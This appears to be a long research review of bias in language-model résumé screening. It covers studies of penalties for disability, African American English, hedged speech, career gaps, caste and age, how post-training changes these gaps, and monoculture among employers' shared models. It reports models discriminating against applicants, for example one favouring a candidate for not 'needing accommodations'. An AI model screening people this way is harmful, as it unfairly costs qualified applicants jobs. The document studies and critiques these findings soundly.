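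At least one such remark appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% (26 of 60) of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The second figure suggests that the eight measures are broad. One of them flags a manager who says that assistive technology makes a blind employee as productive as anyone else. Phutane and colleagues object that this remark makes the person's competence conditional on a device, but a well-meaning manager could also say it when starting to plan an adjustment.

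Some types of remark increased up to 58-fold, but an increase that large is possible only when the starting rate is below 2%. The remarks also differed by disability. Models tended to credit autistic candidates with exceptional focus and pattern recognition. This praise is based on the diagnosis and would not appear as a penalty in a scoring test. Three of the measures also rose by 10% to 51% when the disabled candidate was a woman, transgender or Dalit (from the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy), compared with 6% for men and for Brahmins, who are at the top. Commercial moderation tools, which many developers use to catch abusive text, flagged none of the conversations.

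These results don't show who would have got the job, because the eight measures score wording. The two earlier experiments are stronger evidence of a penalty in selection, though both are small or artificial. A comparison of 29 models also found a disability penalty, which makes it less likely that the two experiments' findings were flukes.

### Dialect as a hidden signal of race

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules, and "they be feelin too real" follows one of them. Most applicants would not write a CV in it, but it can reach a model through a recorded interview, a chat window or a social-media post.

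Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a paper in *Nature*, tested how 12 models responded to it. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and a second set of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a prompt about the person who had said it, never mentioned race, and measured how probable the model found various continuations. For an occupation, the score is in essence

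association = average of log [P(job | African American English) / P(job | standard English)]

A negative score means that the model links the job more with standard English than with African American English. The average across 84 occupations was −0.046, so the dialect made the average job roughly 4% or 5% less probable. This shift was small but varied by job. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links with African American English, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and musician were among the strongest. Differences in dialect association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

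The models' associations with the dialect were also more negative than their answers when asked openly about African Americans. GPT-4's adjectives for African Americans were all positive, while those for speakers of the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. The open stereotypes were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, but the hidden ones had not changed significantly.

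The content of the training text, including parodies of Black speech, is a more likely source of this prejudice than the scarcity of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because quality filters remove it. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause, larger models should be less prejudiced, because they handle the dialect better. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting the dialect but more negative about its speakers. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. Scarcity may matter more in post-training, where the usual examples do not teach a model to treat African American English and standard English alike.

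These models are old, but newer ones produce the same result. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read short personal introductions in both dialects and answered yes-or-no questions about the writer. All 19 rated the writer as hireable less often when the introduction was in African American English. The difference averaged 30.5 percentage points and was statistically significant for 14 of the models.

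Törnberg also ran a name test on the same 19 models, with the opposite result. All of them called people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names 7.6 points more often. An auditor who changed only the names would report that these models favour Black applicants. Törnberg attributes this to developers correcting the bias that is easiest to test for. The data are consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it, because the study did not examine the models before post-training.

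The 30-point figure rests on only 15 pairs of introductions. Some of the penalty may also be for informality rather than dialect, because spellings such as "gon'" or a dropped final g look informal in anyone's writing. A recruiter might reasonably dislike informality in a cover letter but should probably ignore it in a transcript of speech.

The format of the question also affects dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate two dialect versions of the same tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The ratings diverged further when the versions were shown together than when they were shown separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by about 52% on average. The study measured trait ratings, not hiring decisions, but employers often want a ranking, so tests that present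 one applicant at a time may understate the bias.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested was biased against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian, both in the adjectives it chose and in simulated decisions. So a model can be biased against a dialect without any racial association, though race may also contribute to the bias against African American English. The paper also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and presents this as a contradiction of Hofmann and colleagues. The findings may not conflict, because "African American" names a group of people, while "African American Vernacular English" names a way of speaking that schools have long marked as wrong.

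### Hedged answers and polished pages

Style can cost a candidate even within the standard language. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions. The content was the same, but one answer used phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models marked the answers out of five. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. (The abstract says 25.6%, apparently because the calculation divided the difference by the lower score.)

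Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a sign of gender because women hedge more. They quote figures from job interviews of 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men. Because this difference is small, the penalty for hedging would only slightly lower the scores of women as a group, but it would considerably lower the scores of anyone, of either sex, from a place or profession where people speak cautiously.

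The wording and layout of a résumé have a similar effect. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) presented each fictional candidate's qualifications in several versions that differed in wording, structure and polish, and discarded any version that changed the underlying evidence. Models that were good at telling strong candidates from weak ones could still change their decision about the same candidate from one version to the next. Applicants who know what a professional résumé looks like in the employer's country and trade have an advantage unrelated to the job.

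### Career gaps and foreign experience

Software can easily compute an employment gap. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), an analysis of a large set of résumés, measures it as the number of months between the end of one job and the start of the next. The paper lists maternity leave, medical problems and imprisonment among the causes. A long gap can therefore be a proxy for sex or disability, but it is impossible to tell from its length which, if either, it reflects.

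The evidence on whether LLMs penalise employment gaps is much less clear than the evidence on dialect. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models rated statements about whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others. All ten leaned towards agreeing that they do, GPT-5.2 most strongly. But these ratings may not predict screening decisions, since Hofmann and colleagues' models also gave favourable answers when asked about African Americans, yet penalised their dialect. A 2023 audit that Glazko and colleagues cite came closer to testing an actual screening decision, and found limited bias over pregnancy in three chatbots.

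A system's design can also make career gaps irrelevant. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traces what information reaches each step of one recruitment system. The matching step receives skills and job titles but not dates, so an interrupted career doesn't count against a candidate at this step, and a varied one may help by offering more skills to match. It doesn't receive the names of employers or universities either, which removes one way of marking down a foreign degree. The recruiter and the client still read the CV afterwards and can penalise a candidate for a gap or a foreign degree.

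The evidence on foreign experience is about human employers. Keita and colleagues cite a 2011 correspondence experiment by the economist Philip Oreopoulos, in which experience abroad lowered callbacks. A model trained on such callbacks could learn that penalty. An LLM might have learned it from text, but that remains a guess until someone compares the scores of résumés that are identical except that one lists a degree from Toronto and the other a degree from Lahore.

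### Caste, and a null result

Tests for caste bias have produced mixed results. Roy and colleagues used résumés for 14 jobs in India and made 80 versions of each under different Indian names. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with a control set. Four recent models scored each version out of 100. The surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting for any model.

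Some individual scores did differ widely by surname. On one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. On another, Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55, which favours the surname linked to the protected castes. The researchers chose these examples afterwards from thousands of scores. Because the examples point in opposite directions, they look more like unstable scoring than prejudice, though a low score could hurt the applicant either way.

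The same models did have caste associations. When asked to invent names for people in various occupations, they used surnames from the protected groups only 8% to 11% of the time, although these groups make up about 29% of the population. As with GPT-3.5's invented résumés, the association appeared when the models invented a person but did not visibly affect their scores when they assessed full résumés.

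Roy and colleagues ran a parallel test with American names. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between racial and gender groups, while Nemotron showed 29 significant differences. They warn that a model without significant differences is not necessarily neutral. Their review of other research on caste also found mixed results. They report that Zaveri and Shah found in 2025 that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while Rao and colleagues found no significant effect when they changed names in Indian interview transcripts.

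These null results are hard to compare with the dialect findings because a surname is one word in a document full of other evidence, while a dialect appears in every sentence. Phutane and colleagues stated the caste in their prompts and did find that caste changed what models wrote.

### When the usual path does predict performance

An employer might reply that some conventions exist for a reason. A surgeon without the usual degree should score low, skills can fade during a long absence, and a copy editor needs standard English. If unusual candidates perform worse on average, a model that scores them lower is working as intended.

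To find out whether a career gap matters, an employer would need to estimate something like

performance = a + b × skill + c × gap

where c is the difference in performance that remains between people of equal skill. If c is close to zero, the penalty only loses the employer good staff. Because the files show outcomes only for people the employer hired, estimating c properly would mean taking on some applicants with gaps whom it would normally reject. The employer would also need a measure of performance that does not depend on supervisors who distrust gaps.

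Hardly anyone has this evidence. The research that *BiasLab* reviews is mostly about the stigma of gaps and the pay people lose, not how well they work once hired. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) say that few studies have measured whether LLM screening decisions are valid. One reason is that outsiders lack a large set of résumés that have a known correct ranking and were not in the models' training data. Their method audits a screener without such a ranking. Roy and colleagues used a version of it when they removed required qualifications from a résumé and checked that the score fell. This test can show that a model's score responds to SQL on a CV, but not that people who know SQL do the job better, let alone that people without a gap do.

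An employer may not have enough data to assess rare profiles. Suppose 70% of its usual recruits succeed and it wants to know whether the rate for another group is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 350 people from each group. It can probably find 350 people with career gaps, but no ordinary employer has 350 deaf billing clerks, so it can't tell from its own data whether the penalty for them is justified.

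When a hiring model scores applicants lower for their dialect, the legal question, as in other disparate impact cases, is whether standard English matters for the job. A newspaper could show that more easily than a warehouse could.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause undue hardship, and the test is whether the applicant could do the essential parts of the job with them. A model trained on past performance instead predicts how well applicants would do under the conditions in which past employees worked. Suppose deaf clerks processed 40 invoices a day in an office that gave instructions by telephone, and 55, the same as everyone else, after it switched to written messages. A model trained on the earlier records would learn a shortfall of 15 invoices that the employer had a duty to remove. Even though the prediction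 would be accurate for the old office, it would not justify rejecting anyone.

Employers may not reject a candidate because they would need an accommodation, but Kamruzzaman and Kim found this reasoning in their models' explanations. Mistral favored one candidate because having no disability suggested that he had "built a career without needing accommodations".

The duty to accommodate disabled applicants covers the hiring test as well as the job. If transcription software garbles a deaf applicant's speech, the score reflects the software's errors. A complaint against Intuit and HireVue concerns access to an automated interview. Employers can check for such problems when enough people are affected. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 study of about 400,000 people who took an interactive hiring assessment, some of them with accommodations for colour-blindness, dyslexia or ADHD. The scoring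 models were built to avoid disparate impact, and the study found that they did so for people who used the accommodations. But those are three of the more common conditions, and few employers will ever have 400,000 applicants to check.

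## Comparing models before and after post-training

An audit of a finished LLM cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from pretraining or post-training. When a developer publishes both the base and post-trained versions of a model, researchers can give them the same vacancies and candidates. Both versions share the same pretraining, so a consistent difference in their choices must come from post-training. If pretraining text alone caused a gap, the base model would already have it.

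The method works only where the base model is public, which rules out GPT-5 and Gemini. It also requires the base model to give sensible answers.

### Gender, race and disability

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated 100 candidates for each of 177 US occupations, using public data on the skills, education and experience each occupation requires. They made eight versions of every résumé, varying the candidate's stated gender, race (Black or white) and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each model then chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The researchers tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models. Two of the post-trained models shared a base, so the researchers could compare ten pairs of base and post-trained models.

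The two candidates in each contest also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = group effects + qualification effects + effect of being listed first

Each group effect is a log discrimination ratio. Suppose a woman and an equally qualified man compete 100 times and the woman wins 53. The ratio is 53/47, or about 1.13, and its natural logarithm is 0.12. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means a penalty.

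Taken together, the 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (log ratio 0.119), Black candidates 8% more often than white ones (0.079), and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones (−0.066). Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women to that of about one extra year of education. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some also favoured disabled candidates, but the average effect was a clear penalty.

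In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. The percentages are large because the base models had almost no gaps. The table converts the estimates for the matched pairs into a candidate's chance of beating an otherwise identical rival from the comparison group. It also shows how much work experience would have the same effect on the model's choice.

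| Candidate | Chance of winning, base | Chance of winning, post-trained | Equivalent experience, base | Equivalent experience, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black, against white | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

An increase of 396% thus amounts to between two and three extra wins in 100 contests. The percentages are also imprecise, because the base models' log ratio for Black candidates was 0.019, with a confidence interval from about 0.010 to 0.027. Dividing the same increase by the two ends of that interval gives a range of about 280% to 770%.

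Wang and colleagues compare their results with a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers responded 32% less often to Black applicants and 41% less often to disabled ones. These gaps are larger than the models' 8% or 9% preference for Black candidates and 6% penalty for disabled ones, but the meta-analysis covers several countries. The large US employers that Kline and colleagues tested contacted Black applicants only about 8% less often than white ones. Employers in such experiments also usually infer race from a name, whereas these models were given it explicitly.

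Candidates with no work experience did worse. Their résumés had no work section, the only place that described general skills, and post-training introduced an extra penalty for those who were women, Black or disabled. Post-trained models chose a disabled candidate without experience about 11% less often than an identical non-disabled one, compared with about 7% less often for candidates with experience. A disabled school-leaver may therefore face a larger penalty than average. Human employers who lack information about an applicant sometimes rely on low expectations of the applicant's group in the same way.

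### Why small gaps in a base model prove little

The base models in this experiment hardly responded to qualifications either. The regression on education, experience, grades and skills explained essentially none of their choices, compared with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that runs from about 0 to 1) of 0.29 for the post-trained models. Choosing candidates at random would produce no gender gap, so the absence of a gap is not enough to show that a model selects fairly.

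Random answers can also hide a preference. Suppose a model favours women 60 to 40 when it compares two candidates, but answers at random nine times out of ten. Women will be chosen 51% of the time. If post-training only stops the random answers, that share will rise to 60%, and a researcher who compares the two stages will report a tenfold increase in bias, from 1 to 10 percentage points above an even split.

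One way to check for this is to compare the growth in the gaps with the growth in the weight on qualifications, which was 235% to 352%, depending on the qualification. Much of the growth in the advantages for women and Black candidates could therefore come from the models becoming less random, though both advantages grew somewhat more than the weight on qualifications. The disability penalty grew by less than the weight on any qualification, so its equivalent in work experience fell from 4.4 months to 2.6.

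The right measure depends on the question. What matters to disabled applicants is their chance of winning, which fell after post-training. For finding the cause, the comparison with qualifications is more useful. The base models already had a small penalty against disabled applicants, and it became more visible once the models started to judge candidates at all. The comparison therefore does not support the idea that post-training created the bias.

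### How often post-training data discusses disability

Wang and colleagues prefer another explanation, based on what the post-training data contains. Olmo 3 was the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. One of its post-training collections has about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 deal with safety, such as refusing harmful requests. The researchers had an LLM classify these safety examples and checked a sample of its answers against human judgements, which agreed with it at least 98% of the time.

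Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The difference was larger among examples about how people from each group are perceived or treated, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocated equal standing for each group, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

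The researchers also measured how far changing one statement about a candidate, for example from non-disabled to disabled, pushed a model's internal numbers towards choosing that candidate. They did this at each layer, meaning each successive step of the model's calculation. At the final layer of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training had shifted this effect by +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive, though still the smallest.

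So disability has both the least coverage in the data and the least favourable shift in the model. But this is a correlation across three groups in one model family, and race, gender and disability differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues note that the usual norm for race and gender is to ignore the trait, while disability law requires employers to make accommodations, and a model may learn the simpler norm more easily. The correlation is also imperfect, since examples about treatment and equality covered race more than gender, yet women had a larger advantage than Black candidates across the 20 models.

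The count also leaves out about 95% of the collection. Ordinary examples about writing CVs or choosing staff might affect hiring decisions more than examples about refusing harmful requests. Showing that scarcity causes the penalty would require adding examples about disability, repeating the post-training and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

### Older applicants

Bone and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study age. They tested the base and post-trained versions of ten recent open-weight models, each from a different developer, and generated ten contests for each of 76 occupations. In each contest, the model chose between two short profiles for a vacancy. The researchers gave one profile a name that signalled race and gender, and a graduation year that implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran each version 20 times, listing that profile first in half of the runs,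 and counted how often the model chose it.

In the paper's regression, base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and post-trained models chose them 5.7 points less often. The abstract describes this 3.6-point difference as post-trained models being "3.6% less likely" to call back older applicants. Because a candidate in a two-way contest wins about half the time, the difference amounts to roughly 7% fewer wins.

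The age gap widened in eight of the ten models. In the table, the weight on matching skills shows how strongly a model's choice depended on how similar a candidate's skills were to those in the vacancy. The models are listed in order of their base version's weight.

| Model | Weight on matching skills, base | Weight on matching skills, post-trained | Age gap in points, base | Age gap in points, post-trained |
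|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 2.96 | −3 | −1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 3.01 | −6 | −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | 3.13 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | 2.37 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | 2.55 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | 3.29 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0 | −5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 2.83 | 0 | −10 |

Granite had the largest shift. Its base version showed no age gap, but it also did not respond to differences in skills, so the missing gap is not evidence of fairness. In the bottom half of the table, the age gap grew by about five points on average. In the top half, where the base models already responded to skills, it grew by about two, though it shrank in Qwen and Falcon. GLM and Olmo are the best evidence that post-training can add to age bias, because their base versions already distinguished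 between candidates by skill and their age gaps still clearly grew.

With Olmo's published copies, the researchers could also compare the steps within post-training. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and a final stage rewards correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. Olmo's age gap went from −5.1 points in the base model to −10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little, ending at −9.3. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest improvement in matching skills to vacancies. The gap probably widened because of the example answers or the way the model learned from them. However, this is one model, and Bone and colleagues did not search the examples for remarks about age.

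The profiles may also have contributed. Each showed a current job title and a graduation year but no work history. Someone who graduated in 1991 and someone who graduated in 2018 could have the same title, and a model might infer that the older person's career had stalled. A fuller résumé might weaken or strengthen that inference.

The results for race and gender were less consistent. Post-training raised the callback rate of Black applicants by 1.5 points on average, but nearly all of this came from Gemma and Granite, whose base versions had penalised Black names by about seven points. The callback rate of women rose by 1.1 points on average, and about half of this came from Nemotron.

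In Olmo, the small advantage for Black names disappeared after post-training, but in the other experiment, an explicit statement that a candidate was Black had a favourable effect inside the model that grew fivefold. The two experiments used different cues and different résumés, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Gao and colleagues also suspected that post-training was why later models reversed GPT-3.5's preference for white names, but the matched pairs suggest that the effect of post-training on racial preferences varies a great deal between developers.

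### When the models agree on whom to reject

An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply to another, and many of the large US firms that Kline and colleagues tested treated Black and white applicants almost equally. If every employer's software had the same bias, applying elsewhere would not help.

Systemic exclusion means that every employer or model that assesses a person rejects them. Bone and colleagues used a slightly looser definition, counting a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the runs. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, and averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

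Most of the rise in the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3% has little to do with bias. If ten models chose between paired candidates at random, about 1% of candidates at most would lose with nine of them. If the models always picked the better candidate in each pair, the other candidate would lose with all ten, and so would half of all candidates. The exclusion rate therefore rises as models get better at judging candidates, as long as they apply the same job requirements.

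To separate shared judgement from shared bias, the researchers averaged each model's choices over the eight versions of a candidate. This removes the effects of race, gender and age and leaves those of the candidate's other features. The average correlation between two models' averaged choices rose by 0.38 with post-training. The correlation between changes in their choices from one version of the same candidate to another rose by just 0.09. After post-training, the models agreed much more about skills and job titles, and a little more about which groups to favour.

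The differences between groups can come only from the demographic signals, because all eight versions of a candidate had the same qualifications. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 points in the base models to 9.5 points after post-training. The ratio between them fell from nearly three to one to less than two to one, because exclusion rose for every group.

The level of exclusion also depends heavily on how the researchers asked the models to judge applicants. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion among post-trained models ranged from 47% to 55% across groups, compared with less than 1% for base models. Older applicants again did worst, so the ordering by age is more reliable than the 17.3% figure.

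### Why similar training could produce similar rejections

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that decision-makers whose systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. They measure this as

homogenisation = observed share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the failures were independent

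If three employers each independently reject half of their applicants, 12.5% of people will be rejected by all three. If the observed share is 25%, the measure is 25% divided by 12.5%, or 2. Dividing by the expected share matters because strict employers will reject many of the same people even if their systems are unrelated.

In experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. In an image task, models built from a shared pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' expectations. None of these tasks involved hiring, but the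 paper notes that about 700 companies used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue, in 2021.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that rejection by everyone can be justified, as when someone who has not passed the bar exam applies to work as a lawyer. Such cases are hard to tell from shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and compared some of the ratings with those of human raters. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors.

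The figure is high, but human mistakes inflate it. If a rater scores a good résumé too low, every model that scores it correctly appears to make the same error. The result shows that LLMs' scores are more similar to each other than to the human raters' scores, and some of that similarity could come from the models scoring résumés correctly.

Buying LLMs from different suppliers only partly reduced exclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% received none.

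Shared software can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that choose from the same applicants, one after the other. Each firm can use either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that both share. Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding. Each recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm ranks her first 56% of the time, second 22% and third 22%.

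If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 78% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter ranks her above the remaining applicant 62.5% of the time, so one of the firms hires her about 81% of the time overall. Here, a separate second opinion raises her chance of being hired more than the algorithm's extra accuracy does. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to give it up. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

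Later theoretical results are more encouraging. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that outcomes can improve greatly when firms account for their rivals instead of all interviewing the candidates at the top of the shared list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

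### Whether shared software leaves more people without work

Raghavan himself has since argued that the worry about exclusion is overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. When the top candidate accepts an offer, the next firm moves down the list. An exclusion rate that counts interviews or head-to-head contests does not account for this.

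In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, firms adjusted their offers until they had filled their places. Sharing one LLM then helped the applicants who got jobs, because the most popular candidates could choose their favorite of several offers. It also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

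Shared software can still change which ten people are left out, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that it doesn't necessarily make the exclusion of a whole group more likely. If nobody knows anything about the algorithms, every set of ten people is equally likely to be left out under a shared algorithm or a mixture. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared one is sure to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when hiring depends on a single ranking.

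Their argument compares one algorithm with many different ones, but on age the ten post-trained models were not very different. All of them favoured younger applicants, by one to 13 points, so an older applicant would gain little if employers bought models from ten developers instead of one. Variety protects people only against biases that the models do not share. On race, the models were closer to neutral after post-training, so there is less bias for variety to offset.

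### The case for pretraining

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Stereotyping is among them, but most have nothing to do with protected groups.

The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of post-training examples. They trained each base model on each collection three times and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models trained on the same examples should have similar scores if post-training determines a model's biases, while models with the same base should have similar scores if pretraining determines them.

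Models with the same base resembled each other more than models post-trained on the same examples did. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by base scored 0.10, grouping them by post-training examples scored 0.03, and grouping them at random scored 0.01. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained. Even 0.10 is a loose grouping, so the base only partly explains which models resemble each other.

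A base model can apparently have a tendency that hardly shows until post-training brings it out, which helps to reconcile this with the hiring experiments. Before post-training, the believability of a conclusion had almost no effect on how either base model judged a valid argument, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual post-training, the scores were −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When the researchers swapped the two models' post-training examples, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, so the direction apparently depends more on the base model than on the examples.

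If hiring works the same way, the pretraining text may still be a source of bias even when base models show only small gaps. Wang and colleagues' averages fit this account. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones, and the average age gap was negative before post-training and grew afterwards. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found something similar when it scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that named an occupation and a demographic group. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same.

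This explanation fits the results for race less well. Gemma and Granite had a clear penalty for Black names as base models and almost none after post-training, so post-training must have done more in this case than bring out an existing tendency.

Itzhak and colleagues tested only post-training on example answers, without preference training, and neither collection of examples was designed to change how a model treats race or sex. A developer who tries to change this behaviour may well have more effect. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so a difference between them cannot be attributed to pretraining data alone.

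To determine whether pretraining or post-training is the main cause of the age gap, researchers could swap post-training examples between base models and have the resulting models choose between job applicants. The examples would be the main cause if the gap moved with them, and pretraining would be if the gap stayed with the base model. Blaming the pretraining text in particular would require pretraining the same model on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues rule out as too expensive.

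### Which data counts as training data

In the matched pairs, models trained only on pretraining text had small average gaps, and larger gaps appeared after training on examples that developers had selected or written. Those examples are also training data, although people who blame biased training data usually mean pretraining text, with its associations between jobs and groups, or an employer's old records. The examples can be biased even if each one is polite and accurate, for instance if they often discuss fairness to women but seldom discuss fairness to disabled people.

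With this wider meaning, the claim that biased data causes LLMs to discriminate remains plausible. But the usual explanation, that models copy past hiring decisions, does not easily account for the preference for women and Black candidates, since those decisions mostly favored white candidates over Black ones. The preference looks more like a side effect of attempts to correct for past decisions, although no study has yet traced it to particular examples. The age penalty could have either cause.

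The distinction also affects who can reduce the bias. Nobody can check a large web crawl line by line, but Wang and colleagues classified all 110,295 of Olmo's safety examples for three groups. A developer can change such a collection and repeat post-training without retraining the model from scratch.

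## Experiments that try to remove the bias

If deleting names, changing the instructions or rebalancing the training records closes a gap between groups, that is evidence of what caused the gap. A remedy also has to leave the software able to pick good candidates.

### Deleting names and pronouns

Redacting names is the most common remedy, and in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues it would have removed part of the bias. Where a candidate's name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap between men and women. The rest came from gendered wording, which redaction leaves in place.

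In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much models can infer from a résumé without a name. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, while another might list a robotics club and building computers. Models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with F1 scores of at least 0.911, where F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1.

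Candidates' languages alone were enough to reveal their ethnicity, but identifying their gender took several clues. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 on gender when given only the languages, 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

An employer could delete the languages too. Tan and colleagues always removed them last, so their test could not show whether the other details alone reveal ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed only English. Only the sentences about community work, activities and interests varied. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background, one of five, about 76% of the time. The models were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Software can delete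 a language field automatically, but removing these clues means cutting whole sentences, some of which may describe relevant experience.

A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily use it. In head-to-head comparisons, the 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested ranked résumés suggesting Chinese men highest and those suggesting Indian applicants lowest. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but the models agreed on the order far more than chance would explain. Some of the gap might also reflect real qualifications, since a robotics club could be an advantage in some jobs. However, when the researchers changed only the language listed on the résumé, for jobs that required no particular language, the version listing Chinese still won most often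 in all four models they tested.

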